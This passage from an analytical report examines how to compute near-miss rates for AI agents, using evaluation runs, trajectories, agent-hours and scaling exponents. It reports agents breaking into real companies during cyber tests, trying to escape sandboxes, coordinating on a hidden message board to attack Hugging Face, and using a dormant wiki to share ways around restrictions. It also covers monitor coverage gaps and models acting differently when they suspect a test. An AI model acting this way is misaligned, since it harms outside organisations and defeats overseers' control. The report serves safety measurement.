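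### Departures and flight hours

A run can last a minute or a day, so hours may be a better denominator. Aviation has the same choice between flights and hours, and airline accident statistics usually report accidents per million departures. This is because most accidents happen around take-off and landing, and every flight has one of each regardless of its length.

Two hypothetical airlines have equally good crews and aircraft. One flies one-hour routes, and the other flies ten-hour routes. At both, take-off and landing together produce 20 serious incidents per million flights, and cruising produces 1 per million hours.

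| | Short routes | Long routes |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Flight hours | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Incidents at take-off or landing | 20 | 2 |
| Incidents while cruising | 1 | 1 |
| Rate per million flights | 21 | 30 |
| Rate per million hours | 21 | 3 |

The long-haul airline looks seven times as safe as the other per hour flown, but somewhat less safe per departure because its flights are longer. Neither measure is perfect, but departures are much less misleading because most of the hazard comes around takeoff and landing. Hours would be the better choice if most of it came from cruising.

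The same reasoning applies to evaluations:

**expected near misses = a × runs + b × hours**

Here *a* is the hazard of each run, whatever its length, and *b* is the hazard of each additional hour. A wrong network setting contributes to *a*, because an engineer makes that mistake before the model starts, while behaviour that emerges as the model works contributes to *b*.

Anthropic's incidents suggest that the length of a run matters a good deal for agents. The affected runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the models departed from their task at very different stages. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at action 30 of about 1,880 and settled on its harmful plan by about action 70, but it did not get into a real company's systems until more than three-quarters of the way through. The research model began breaking into an outside system a little past the halfway point. Opus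 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target and attacked the real company only in the last eighth of the run. If each run had stopped halfway, none of the three break-ins would have happened.

The risk here seems to have depended more on how long the run lasted than on the fact that a run was started, but it wasn't constant over time. The research model searched for other targets after the machine it was supposed to attack shut down automatically, as it was set to do after 24 hours. A run that finished before the shutdown could not have gone wrong in that way. A single hourly rate would spread this risk evenly over the whole run, including the hours before the shutdown, when it didn't exist.

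Run length also depends on difficulty. A model that finds the flag in 20 minutes ends its run, so the long runs are mostly those where the model is stuck. Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but another configuration error prevented it, and it then tried to give up seven more times. The extra hours gave it more time to do harm, but the impossible task was at least as much a cause.

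The incident itself also caused some of the hours. Mythos 5 spent most of its session carrying out a plan it chose near the start. Epidemiologists stop counting a person's time at risk of a disease once that person catches it. A developer could likewise count each run's hours only up to the first near miss. A 30-hour run that has its first near miss in its second hour would then add two hours to the denominator.

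Reporting runs by length is probably the most informative solution. Suppose 140,000 of the 141,006 runs had lasted less than ten hours and the other 1,006 had lasted longer. All six affected runs would be in the longer group, for a rate of 1 in 168, and the shorter group would have none. Anthropic hasn't published such a breakdown, but the overall rate of 1 in 23,501 could easily hide a difference this large.

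At the fictional developer, evaluation hours grew from 50,000 to 400,000 and reports per 1,000 hours fell by 83 percent. If the number of evaluation runs had risen from 100,000 to 200,000 over the same period, the average run would have grown from half an hour to two hours, and reports per 1,000 runs would have fallen from 1.2 to 0.8, or 33 percent. Much of the fall per hour would then come from longer runs. To find out whether the extra hours were as dangerous as the earlier ones, the company would have to look at when in a run its near misses began.

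As with chip-hours, faster hardware raises the rate per hour even when behaviour doesn't change. Monitoring can also change the rate. In August, Anthropic introduced monitors that halt a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Halting runs early slightly reduces the total hours, and some events that would have become incidents count as near misses instead.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs at the UK institute

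The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded a far higher rate. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026, in which seven models attacked simulated networks. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to win approval for it. A human reviewer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

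Ten runs in 122 is 8.2 percent, about 1,900 times the share of affected runs in Anthropic's July review. Several differences in method contributed to this gap. AISI gave every agent internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' maximum capabilities. It also counted failed attempts, whereas Anthropic's three incidents were all successful break-ins. AISI's staff examined all 122 runs with a combination of automated scanning and expert reading, which would not have been possible for the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's review.

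The test was also hard. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods, but that this isn't the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

The 8.2 percent is an average over models that behaved very differently.

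| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If AISI had run each of the seven models equally often and each had behaved as it did here, the overall share would have been about 3.4 percent. The 8.2 percent figure partly reflects AISI's decision to give more than a third of its runs to Mythos 5. The zero for the other models is not very reassuring, because they averaged about nine runs each. A model that misbehaves in a quarter of its runs has roughly a 7 percent chance of completing nine without incident.

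Dividing the 19 actions by 122 runs would be worse. AISI says the actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. Even the ten runs were not independent, because that activity left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, making the same behaviour more likely in later runs.

AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. Its test was meant to find out whether models were capable of this behaviour under permissive conditions, and two of the seven were.

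### The 1.5 percent for Claude Opus 5.5

Mills reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs. In that test, the model could complete its task only by escaping. Anthropic's September post describes a test of this type, in which an AI model acts as an automated auditor, inventing scenarios and playing the other parts in them. The auditor gives the tested model ordinary software work that it can't finish without crossing a boundary. Anthropic also built a capture-the-flag version modelled on the July incidents and measured how often each model took a severely harmful action in 150 runs.

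| Model | Tried to escape the sandbox | Severely harmful action in capture-the-flag |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 56% | 21% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 27% |
| Opus 4.7 | 48% | 22% |
| Opus 4.8 | 35% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 59% | 82% |
| Sonnet 5 | 26% | 12% |
| Opus 5 | 15% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0% | 33% |

Mythos 5.1 has the best result on the escape test but the third worst on a related test, where it took a severely harmful action in a third of the runs. A developer that published only the escape test could claim to have eliminated the problem.

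None of these percentages estimates how often the models do such things in ordinary work. The auditor actively tries to bring out bad behaviour, so Anthropic expects the rates to be higher than a fixed environment would produce. It also doesn't know how often the conditions that provoke it, such as an impossible task or unclear authorisation, arise in real use. An everyday rate would need both pieces of information:

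**everyday rate = share of ordinary runs with such a temptation × chance that the model gives in**

The 1.5 percent is at best an estimate of how often the model tries to escape when a run contains an impossible task and a way out of the sandbox. If one ordinary run in 1,000 contained both, the model would try to escape in 1.5 of every 100,000 runs. If one in ten did, it would try in 150 of every 100,000. Nobody has published how often ordinary runs contain both, so the everyday rate is unknown.

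The second part is unstable too. In November Anthropic released Siren, a test of what models do when they can get out of a sandbox (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, 2026). It has more than 1,700 scenarios in deliberately weakened sandboxes. The model receives routine work, and something useful for that work lies outside the sandbox. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 and three other recent models looked or reached outside in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios. In 0.6 to 1.6 percent, they misused what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allowed.

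Opus 5.5 thus has a rate of 1.5 percent in one test and at least 21 percent in another. Part of the gap comes from the definition, since Siren's larger figure includes only looking outside. The prompt also affects the rate. When Anthropic described the sandbox and its rules to the model, the share that reached outside fell to about 2 percent or less, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). A few sentences of instructions changed the rate more than tenfold, with the same models and sandboxes.

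Models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. Anthropic detected that suspicion in 67 percent of Siren scenarios with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and according to Infobae, it can't tell whether models stay within bounds because they suspect a trap. If they do, the test understates what they would do in real work. The capture-the-flag results could overstate it. The newer models took harmful actions there only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might have held back if they had believed the targets were real. But in the original incident, Mythos 5 attacked real systems while stating that the environment was simulated.

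Such tests are more useful for comparing models. If every model faces the same scenarios under the same instructions, a fall from 35 percent for Opus 4.8 to 15 percent for Opus 5 is evidence of better behaviour in that kind of situation. The comparison fails once the scenarios change, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Anthropic has broadened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents.

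A developer that pools these tests with its ordinary evaluations will get a rate that depends mostly on how many traps it sets. Suppose that in year 1 it sets 1,000 traps and the models fall for 20 percent of them, while 99,000 ordinary runs produce 10 near misses. The total is 210 near misses in 100,000 runs, or 2.1 per 1,000. In year 2 it sets 10,000 traps and the models fall for 10 percent, while 190,000 ordinary runs produce 10 near misses. The total is now 1,010 in 200,000 runs, or 5.1 per 1,000. The near-miss rate fell by about half on both kinds of run, yet the pooled rate more than doubled. Reporting the two kinds in separate rows avoids this and removes a reason for a worried manager to set fewer traps.

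## Dividing by what deployed agents do

Near-miss rates from tests depend on how the developer designs the tests. To learn how often near misses happen in ordinary work, a developer has to divide their number by the amount of work its agents do for customers and for its own staff. It can measure that work in several units, from a single response to an hour of running time.

### Five units of agent activity

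| Unit | What counts as one | What the developer must log |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | One response from the model, whether or not it leads to an action | Every call to the model |
| Agent action | One step that does something outside the model | Every tool call, including those that controls blocked |
| Consequential action | One action that deletes, sends, pays or uses credentials | The type of each action and what it affected |
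| Trajectory | All of an agent's steps on one task | An identifier that links every step to its task |
| Agent-hour | One agent running for one hour | The time when each agent started and stopped |

The units run roughly from finest to coarsest, although a trajectory can last a few seconds or more than a day. Model outputs are the easiest to count, and they suit near misses in what a model writes, such as a dangerous instruction that a filter stopped. They work less well for near misses in an agent's actions, because one output may contain only text and another may start several actions.

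Trajectories are harder to count because the developer has to know which steps belong together. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from agents that customers build on Claude and from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. Anthropic sees individual requests from customers' agents but can't reliably link them into sessions, so it drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls and analysed each on its own. It can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish. Anthropic could therefore calculate near misses per action for both sources, but near misses per trajectory only for Claude Code.

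A random sample of actions also gives long tasks more weight. If an agent completes 90 tasks of 10 actions each and 10 tasks of 1,000 actions each, the long tasks are a tenth of all tasks but account for 92 percent of the actions. Most near misses found in such a sample would probably come from long tasks, and they would be weak evidence about a typical task.

Even with complete logs, a developer has to decide where one trajectory ends. Anthropic measures Claude Code's work in turns, which start when Claude begins working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. If each intervention started a new turn, the average session shrank from 6.4 turns to 4.3. Near misses per turn would then rise 49 percent even if the number per session stayed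 the same.

As with chip-hours, greater speed raises the rate per agent-hour. Anthropic offers a mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as fast, so an agent that spent all its time generating output could have 2.5 times as many near misses per hour on the same work. Agent-hours suit hazards that depend on time, such as a password that stays exposed while an agent runs.

A developer needs much the same records for these denominators as for investigating a single event. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers retain activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent uses. A developer that kept these records only for trajectories that went wrong could explain its near misses but couldn't calculate a rate.

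### Whether all miles are alike

Self-driving cars offer a precedent for dividing by activity. Santoro treats crashes per mile as a solved case, and distance has clear advantages, since a car's computer records it and a longer drive gives more opportunities to crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's driverless taxis had 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury per mile than human benchmarks, and 55 percent fewer crashes reported to the police.

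Researchers disagree about which human-driven miles to use for comparison. A mile on a motorway carries a different risk from a mile through a city centre at midnight. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* examines one manufacturer's claim that its cars crashed 43 percent less often at a higher level of automation. Most of that difference came from where people used the system, and controlling for road type reduced it to 10 percent.

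*Dynamic Benchmarks* (2024) reports that earlier comparisons of driverless taxis with human drivers matched their driving only by county, and proposes matching by location and time as well. Waymo (2026) reports that, in such a comparison over 127 million miles, its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same places at the same times. More than half of the avoided crashes (189) fell in the eight hours between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Feng Guo, a statistician at Virginia Tech, argues in Autonomous Vehicle International that meaningful assessments have to account for region, infrastructure and time of day.

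Some choices of benchmark matter much less. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than the overall driving population, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with only the newest human-driven cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. A developer can likewise check how much an adjustment changes the result before debating whether to make it.

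The definition of a crash can matter more than the choice of miles. Cruise, which also ran driverless taxis, compared its first million miles with 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving in San Francisco. The human benchmark was one crash per 15,414 miles, or 65 per million. Counting only crashes with a meaningful risk of injury gave one per 85,027 miles, or 12 per million. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) argues that the method overstated the danger of ride-hail driving. Nationally, police report about 2.1 crashes per million miles.

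That national figure comes from *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), which also calculates 1.67 AI incidents per million autonomous miles. The paper urges caution about this rate, which counts incidents from several jurisdictions but only miles driven in California. A developer would make the same mistake if it divided near misses from all its agents by the actions of its coding agents alone.

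Good mileage data can still leave the rate of the worst outcomes uncertain. Waymo had driven about 220 million miles without a human driver by March 2026. It reports 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries than the human benchmark, a 94 percent reduction, which implies about three such crashes. The 95 percent interval around a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that demonstrating a difference in rare severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles. It also argues that exposure should be treated as part of the question rather than as a later correction.

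### Counting only actions with consequences

Agent actions vary even more than miles. An agent may read a file, check whether a program has finished, or delete a customer's database, and each counts as one action.

*VLADriveBench* (2026), a test of AI driving models, deals with the same problem. The software takes ten steps a second, so ten seconds at a red light adds 100 steps and two seconds of cruising adds 20. A rate per step would mostly describe a stationary car, so the benchmark divides the route into one-metre segments and gives each the same weight.

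Agents can similarly fill a log while waiting. Anthropic's sample included "heartbeat checks", in which agents repeatedly confirm that a system is working. If a developer's agents checked every second instead of every minute, the number of checks would rise 60-fold and near misses per action could fall sharply, even if their other actions were as risky as before.

Counting only consequential actions removes most of this padding. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, gives transferring or accessing sensitive data and making destructive changes as examples of consequential contexts. Anthropic estimated that a narrower group, irreversible actions such as sending an email to a customer, made up 0.8 percent of the tool calls it sampled, or about 8,000 of 998,481.

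At the fictional developer, near-miss reports per agent action fell by 93 percent. Suppose 0.8 percent of the actions in year 1 were consequential, but only 0.1 percent in year 2, because the agents used most of their extra actions to read files and check on programs.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent actions | 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 times as many |
| Consequential actions | 8 million | 20 million | 2.5 times as many |
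| Reports per billion actions | 120 | 8 | −93% |
| Reports per million consequential actions | 15 | 8 | −47% |

Near misses per consequential action fell by half as much. The fall could still come from less reporting, but the company can no longer produce it by adding harmless steps.

The denominator has to include actions that an agent attempted but a control blocked, because a blocked attempt to delete a database, for example, may be the near miss being counted. If the developer divided by completed deletions only, better controls would add near misses to the numerator while removing the same attempts from the denominator.

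Developers also can't easily tell in advance which actions have consequences. The OpenAI research model that reached a public chatbot on 20 September used what looked like routine address lookups. A developer that classed lookups as harmless would count the near miss but leave the actions that led to it out of the denominator. The safest rule is to classify each kind of action by what it could do with the agent's permissions, and to report near misses from kinds classed as harmless in a separate row.

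Outsiders may be unable to apply such a rule. Anthropic can't tell whether its customers' agents carry out real financial trades or simulated ones, and it believes many apparent thefts of data were tests. Claude assigned the categories because privacy limits prevented staff from inspecting the underlying records. The 0.8 percent is a useful rough estimate, but it would be a weak basis for measuring small changes between years.

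### When trajectories get longer

When trajectories get longer, the number of near misses per trajectory can rise while the number per action falls. Suppose a developer's agents complete a million trajectories in each of two periods, but the average length grows from 20 actions to 200. If near misses increase less than tenfold, the rate per trajectory rises and the rate per action falls.

| | Earlier period | Later period | Change |
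|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | 1 million | 1 million | None |
| Agent actions | 20 million | 200 million | 10 times as many |
| Near misses | 100 | 400 | 4 times as many |
| Near misses per 10,000 trajectories | 1 | 4 | +300% |
| Near misses per million actions | 5 | 2 | −60% |

A manager deciding whether an agent may work on a task unattended should use the rate per trajectory, because it gives the risk of starting one more task. That risk has quadrupled. An engineer who wants to know whether new controls have made individual steps safer should use the rate per action, which has fallen by 60 percent. Reviewers have to handle 400 cases, a number that neither rate gives.

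The rate per trajectory can still mislead the manager if the tasks have changed. If each long trajectory now does a job that used to take ten short ones, the short trajectories produced 10 near misses per 10,000 jobs and the long ones produce 4, so giving agents longer tasks has made each job safer. But if the agents are doing the same jobs as before and need 200 actions because they keep retrying, near misses per job have quadrupled. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs a measure of completed work, such as the number of customer requests resolved.

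The rate per action is similarly ambiguous. If the first 20 actions of every trajectory were as hazardous as before, they produced 100 of the later near misses, and the other 180 million produced 300, or 1.7 per million, a third of the old rate. The average would have fallen only because later steps were safer than early ones, perhaps because agents spent them checking their work. If the hazard had fallen by the same proportion at every step, the first 20 actions would have produced about 40 near misses. Logging the step at which each near miss began would show which explanation fits.

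An average length can also hide growth in the longest turns. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the median Claude Code turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but the cutoff for the longest 0.1 percent of turns rose from 25 minutes or slightly less to more than 45 minutes. If near misses cluster in very long turns, the overall rate could rise while the typical turn looked the same. As with evaluation runs, the remedy is to report near misses separately by length.

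Agents can also do the same work in fewer, larger steps. An agent that once deleted five files with five commands may learn to write one script that deletes all five. If the job is as risky as before, near misses per action rise fivefold, while near misses per trajectory stay the same.

### A thousand alerts in tens of millions of trajectories

OpenAI published some of the most useful figures for ordinary agent work in March 2026, in *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*. Over five months, the company monitored tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, some because staff were deliberately testing the system, and none triggered an alert at the highest level. OpenAI said it monitored 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic and that the monitor had also flagged every case employees reported.

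"Tens of millions" could mean anything from 20 million to 90 million, so the alert rate could be anywhere from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90,000. Some of the alerts came from deliberate tests, which widens the range.

| Share of alerts caused by tests | Alerts from ordinary work | Rate with 20 million trajectories | Rate with 90 million trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 90,000 |
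| Half | 500 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 180,000 |
| Nine in ten | 100 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 900,000 |

OpenAI's description rules out the first row, but the true share of tests could be well below or well above half. Strictly speaking, the developer should also remove the staged trajectories from the denominator, but this matters far less than removing them from the near-miss count, because a few thousand would hardly change a total in the tens of millions.

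Some of the remaining alerts may also be false. If reviewers confirmed 60 percent of 500 alerts from ordinary work, the near-miss count would be 300.

The absence of alerts at the highest level limits how common they are likely to be. When an event doesn't occur in *n* independent trials, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate is about 3 divided by *n*. That gives at most 1 in 6.7 million trajectories if the total is 20 million, and 1 in 30 million if it is 90 million. This limit applies only to alerts in internal coding work. Four months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, which a record of safe coding could not have ruled out.

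The 0.1 percent of traffic that OpenAI didn't monitor came mainly from bespoke or local setups, according to OpenAI. These may have had unusual permissions or weaker controls, so they may not resemble the monitored traffic. If they did, and OpenAI measured coverage in trajectories, monitoring them would have added only one moderate alert, whichever total is right. The 99.9 percent figure covers only coding. For the wider category of internal agent traffic, METR estimated that OpenAI monitored roughly 75 to 94 percent up to 21 July 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). At 75 percent coverage, a count of 1,000 alerts would leave out about 333 more if the unmonitored traffic had the same alert rate.

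The match with employee reports is a partial check on what the monitor missed, but its strength depends on how many reports there were. If employees had reported 10 cases and the monitor had flagged them all, it could still be missing up to 26 percent of such cases, at 95 percent confidence. With 50 reports, that upper limit would be about 6 percent. Employees may also have missed the same subtle cases as the monitor.

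### One break-in or 700

All these rates become harder to interpret when agents act together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, examines the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

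| Count | Denominator | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 break-in | 1 set of tests | 1 | Did this set of tests lead to an attack? |
| 1,200 agents on the board | 20,000 to 90,000 agents launched | 1.3% to 6% | What share of agents made contact? |
| 700 attackers | 20,000 to 90,000 agents launched | 0.8% to 3.5% | What share of agents joined the attack? |
| 700 attackers | 1,200 agents on the board | 58% | What share joined once they had made contact? |

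This was one event if grouped by cause, but about 700 if counted by affected trajectory, since each agent was working on its own task. The 58 percent is especially worrying because an agent that reached the board seems to have been more likely than not to join the attack. Dividing by all the agents launched hides this, because most of them never reached the board.

The number of messages is a poor measure of how many incidents occurred. The agents could have sent twice as many messages while attacking the same company, and there would still have been only one break-in. The number does measure how much the agents communicated, which may help investigators understand an incident.

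### Eighteen thousand posts on old websites

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents used a dormant German programming wiki to share answers and ways around restrictions. Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the episode from the wiki's edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers counted roughly 18,000 posts, about 17,000 of them on that wiki and the rest on other sites. The agents posted under more than 3,700 names.

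None of these figures is the number of agents, because an agent can use several names or share one with other agents. The number of posts also depends on what people did, since agents made backup copies when a moderator began deleting pages. Willison, a software developer who published the edits as a searchable database, found that about 13,000 of them were made in one week in June. A weekly count of posts would make this look like a sudden emergency, although the activity on the wiki had begun more than three weeks earlier.

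Websites are another possible unit. A group of volunteers has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds are small, and many have not been independently confirmed. The volunteers can read the posts but usually can't tell which company ran the agents, so they can't count the agents or calculate a rate.

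A public list can also split one episode across several entries or combine two episodes in one. In the OECD's automated monitor of AI incidents in the news, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) puts the start of one episode in May 2023, while *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the same episode to spring 2024. Both dates are wrong, and because they differ, a search for duplicates by date would miss the duplication. A third entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines the wiki episode with the attack on Hugging Face.

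OpenAI handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident but had classified the wiki episode as misalignment research, so its security records might have shown no incidents for the wiki episode. The same activity could also be counted as one episode, 14 websites or 18,000 posts. For a near-miss rate, one episode is the best starting point, with the number of agents and sites recorded beside it.

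### Why a rate per agent assumes independence

A rate such as 700 attackers per 20,000 agents suggests that each agent had a 3.5 percent chance of joining an attack. If the agents had acted independently, another batch of 20,000 under the same conditions would produce about 650 to 750 attackers 95 percent of the time, so the estimate would look very precise.

An agent's chance of joining the attack depended heavily on what other agents had already done. One agent coordinated much of the work and, during its active periods, sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the message board. Wijk and colleagues drew 30 agents' trajectories at random and found that 9 of those agents had received assignments that could be traced back to the coordinator.

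Suppose instead that attacks begin with groups, that each group recruits 700 agents, and that a batch of 20,000 agents produces one group on average. If groups form independently, the next batch has a 37 percent chance of containing no attackers, a 37 percent chance of containing 700, and a 26 percent chance of containing 1,400 or more. On average, 3.5 percent of agents still attack, but a single batch is a poor guide to that average, and a following batch with no attackers wouldn't show that the agents had become safer.

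The rate per agent also combines two problems that call for different solutions:

**agents involved ÷ agents running = (groups formed ÷ agents running) × average agents per group**

Better isolation between agents might keep groups small without making a first agent less likely to misbehave. Changes to the model or its tasks might prevent some groups from forming but not limit how large the others grow. Suppose a developer runs the same number of agents in each of two years. Ten groups of five agents form in the first year, and two groups of 200 form in the second. The number of groups has fallen by 80 percent, while the number of agents involved has risen from 50 to 400.

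A developer could publish the number of groups per million trajectories and the size of each group. It would still need a rule to decide which agents belong to the same group, since agents can use several message boards and separate groups can exchange information. Shared instructions or direct messages are reasonable evidence of a link. If the logs don't show whether agents were linked, the developer can calculate the rate with them counted as one group and as separate groups, then publish the range.

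## Comparing one year with another during growth and reorganisation

Dividing a count by activity only works if near misses grow in proportion to that activity. If a company's agents take 20 times as many actions as they did a year earlier, even a modest departure from proportion can look like a large change in safety. In 2026 AI developers also paused work, searched their records more widely and moved staff between departments, all of which can make a comparison between years invalid.

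### When near misses don't grow in step with activity

A slightly more general formula allows near misses to grow faster or slower than activity:

**N = a × Eᵇ**

If near misses follow the equation N = *a* × E^*b*, where N is the number of near misses and E is exposure, then *a* sets the overall level and *b* determines how N changes as exposure grows. When *b* is 1, doubling exposure doubles near misses, so the rate N ÷ E stays at *a* as the company grows. When *b* is 0.5, a 20-fold rise in exposure multiplies near misses by only about 4.5, the square root of 20. The rate then falls by 78 percent, even though the models and their controls have not improved.

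An exponent below 1 is likely when the developer groups near misses by cause, since extra activity then mostly repeats faults already counted. The exponent for recorded near misses can also be low because people notice a smaller share of them as the volume grows, which is more worrying.

The exponent *b* can exceed 1 when near misses arise between agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950, so ten times as many agents would produce 110 times as many near misses if every pair were equally likely to cause one. But agents seldom interact with every other agent. If each exchanges messages with only four others, 10 agents form 20 pairs and 100 form 200, and *b* is 1 again. The exponent therefore depends partly on how well a developer isolates its agents, and a failure of isolation like the one in the Hugging Face break-in could raise it suddenly.

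Road-safety research has found exponents well below 1. In 2003 Peter Jacobsen, using data from places such as Californian cities and Danish towns, estimated that the number of pedestrians and cyclists struck by motorists rises with about the 0.4 power of the amount of walking and cycling. At that exponent, doubling walking raises collisions by 32 percent and cuts the risk per pedestrian by 34 percent. Jacobsen thought motorists drive differently when they expect pedestrians or cyclists, but people may also walk more where the streets are already safe. Similarly, if an AI developer gives the most work to the agents that have caused the least trouble, its busiest agents will have the lowest near-miss rates, even if scale itself doesn't improve safety.

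The choice of exponent changes how much the fictional developer seems to have improved. Its staff filed 120 reports in year 1 and 160 in year 2, while agent actions grew from 1 billion to 20 billion.

| Exponent | Reports expected in year 2 | Actual reports compared with expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 162 | −1% |
| 0.5 | 537 | −70% |
| 1 | 2,400 | −93% |
| 1.5 | 10,733 | −99% |

Two years of data can't show which row is right, because any exponent fits both counts exactly if *a* can change between the years.

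### Testing whether the exponent is 1

Statisticians often analyse counts with Poisson regression, which assumes that events occur independently of one another. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line:

**log(expected N) = log a + b × log E**

To calculate an ordinary rate, an analyst enters log E as an offset, a term whose coefficient is fixed at 1. This assumes that near misses rise in proportion to E, which the analyst ought to check. To test it, the analyst enters log E as an ordinary variable and estimates its coefficient, *b*. If the 95 percent interval for *b* excludes 1, a simple rate will mislead. If the interval includes 1, the rate may be sound, or there may be too little data to tell.

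Suppose a developer gives the same task to batches of 1,000 and 10,000 agents, with the same model and controls. Reviewers examine every transcript and find 40 near misses in the small batch and 130 in the large one.

**b = log(130 ÷ 40) ÷ log(10,000 ÷ 1,000) = 0.51**

The 95 percent interval runs from 0.36 to 0.67, so it is very unlikely that near misses grew in proportion to the number of agents. A simple rate would have fallen from 40 to 13 per 1,000 agents, and a reader could easily have credited the fall to better controls. The interval is too narrow if agents influence one another, as they did at Hugging Face. Negative binomial regression is safer in that case because it allows counts to vary more than independent events would.

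An experiment like this is more reliable than a regression on past monthly figures. A growing company's exposure rises almost every month while it is also replacing its models and controls, so the regression can't easily separate the effect of scale from the effect of time. Comparing large and small teams within one month avoids this problem, but the teams may do different work.

If the developer has a credible exponent, it can divide each year's count by the number expected at that year's exposure. It should choose the exponent before it sees the count, because otherwise it could pick a row of the table above to suit the result it wants.

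### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July 2026, the day it began searching for break-ins. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the pause in internal evaluations as brief. The company also paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still pending manual review. OpenAI also paused a large RL run during this period, which it restarted on 28 August.

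In a count per calendar year, a paused month counts the same as a working month. If a developer has 20 near misses in each month of normal testing and stops testing for two months, its annual count falls from 240 to 200, or 17 percent, with no change in how its models behave.

Dividing by evaluation runs would solve this if pauses affected all work equally, but a developer is likely to pause its riskiest work first. Suppose cyber tests make up 5 percent of runs and half of all near misses, and the developer suspends them for six months of year 2.

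| Kind of test | Runs, year 1 | Near misses, year 1 | Runs, year 2 | Near misses, year 2 | Near misses per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 50,000 | 120 | 25,000 | 60 | 24 in both years |
| Other | 950,000 | 120 | 950,000 | 120 | 1.3 in both years |
| All | 1,000,000 | 240 | 975,000 | 180 | 2.4, then 1.8 |

The count falls by 25 percent and the overall rate by 23 percent, so dividing by runs corrects almost nothing. As with changes in the mix of staff, the developer can publish a rate for each group or standardise the overall rate to a fixed mix.

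A pause in evaluations can also lead a developer to discover near misses. While its evaluations were suspended, Anthropic ran automated monitors over recent transcripts and found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. If a developer dates near misses by when it finds them, a month with no evaluations can contain several near misses but have no rate, because the denominator is zero.

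Work that resumes after a pause may be done under different conditions. Anthropic restarted its internal cyber tests only after adding the monitors that halt suspicious runs, so a comparison of June with September would combine the effect of these monitors with any change in the models. The comparison is useful for judging whether testing has become safer overall, but it can't show whether the newer models behave better.

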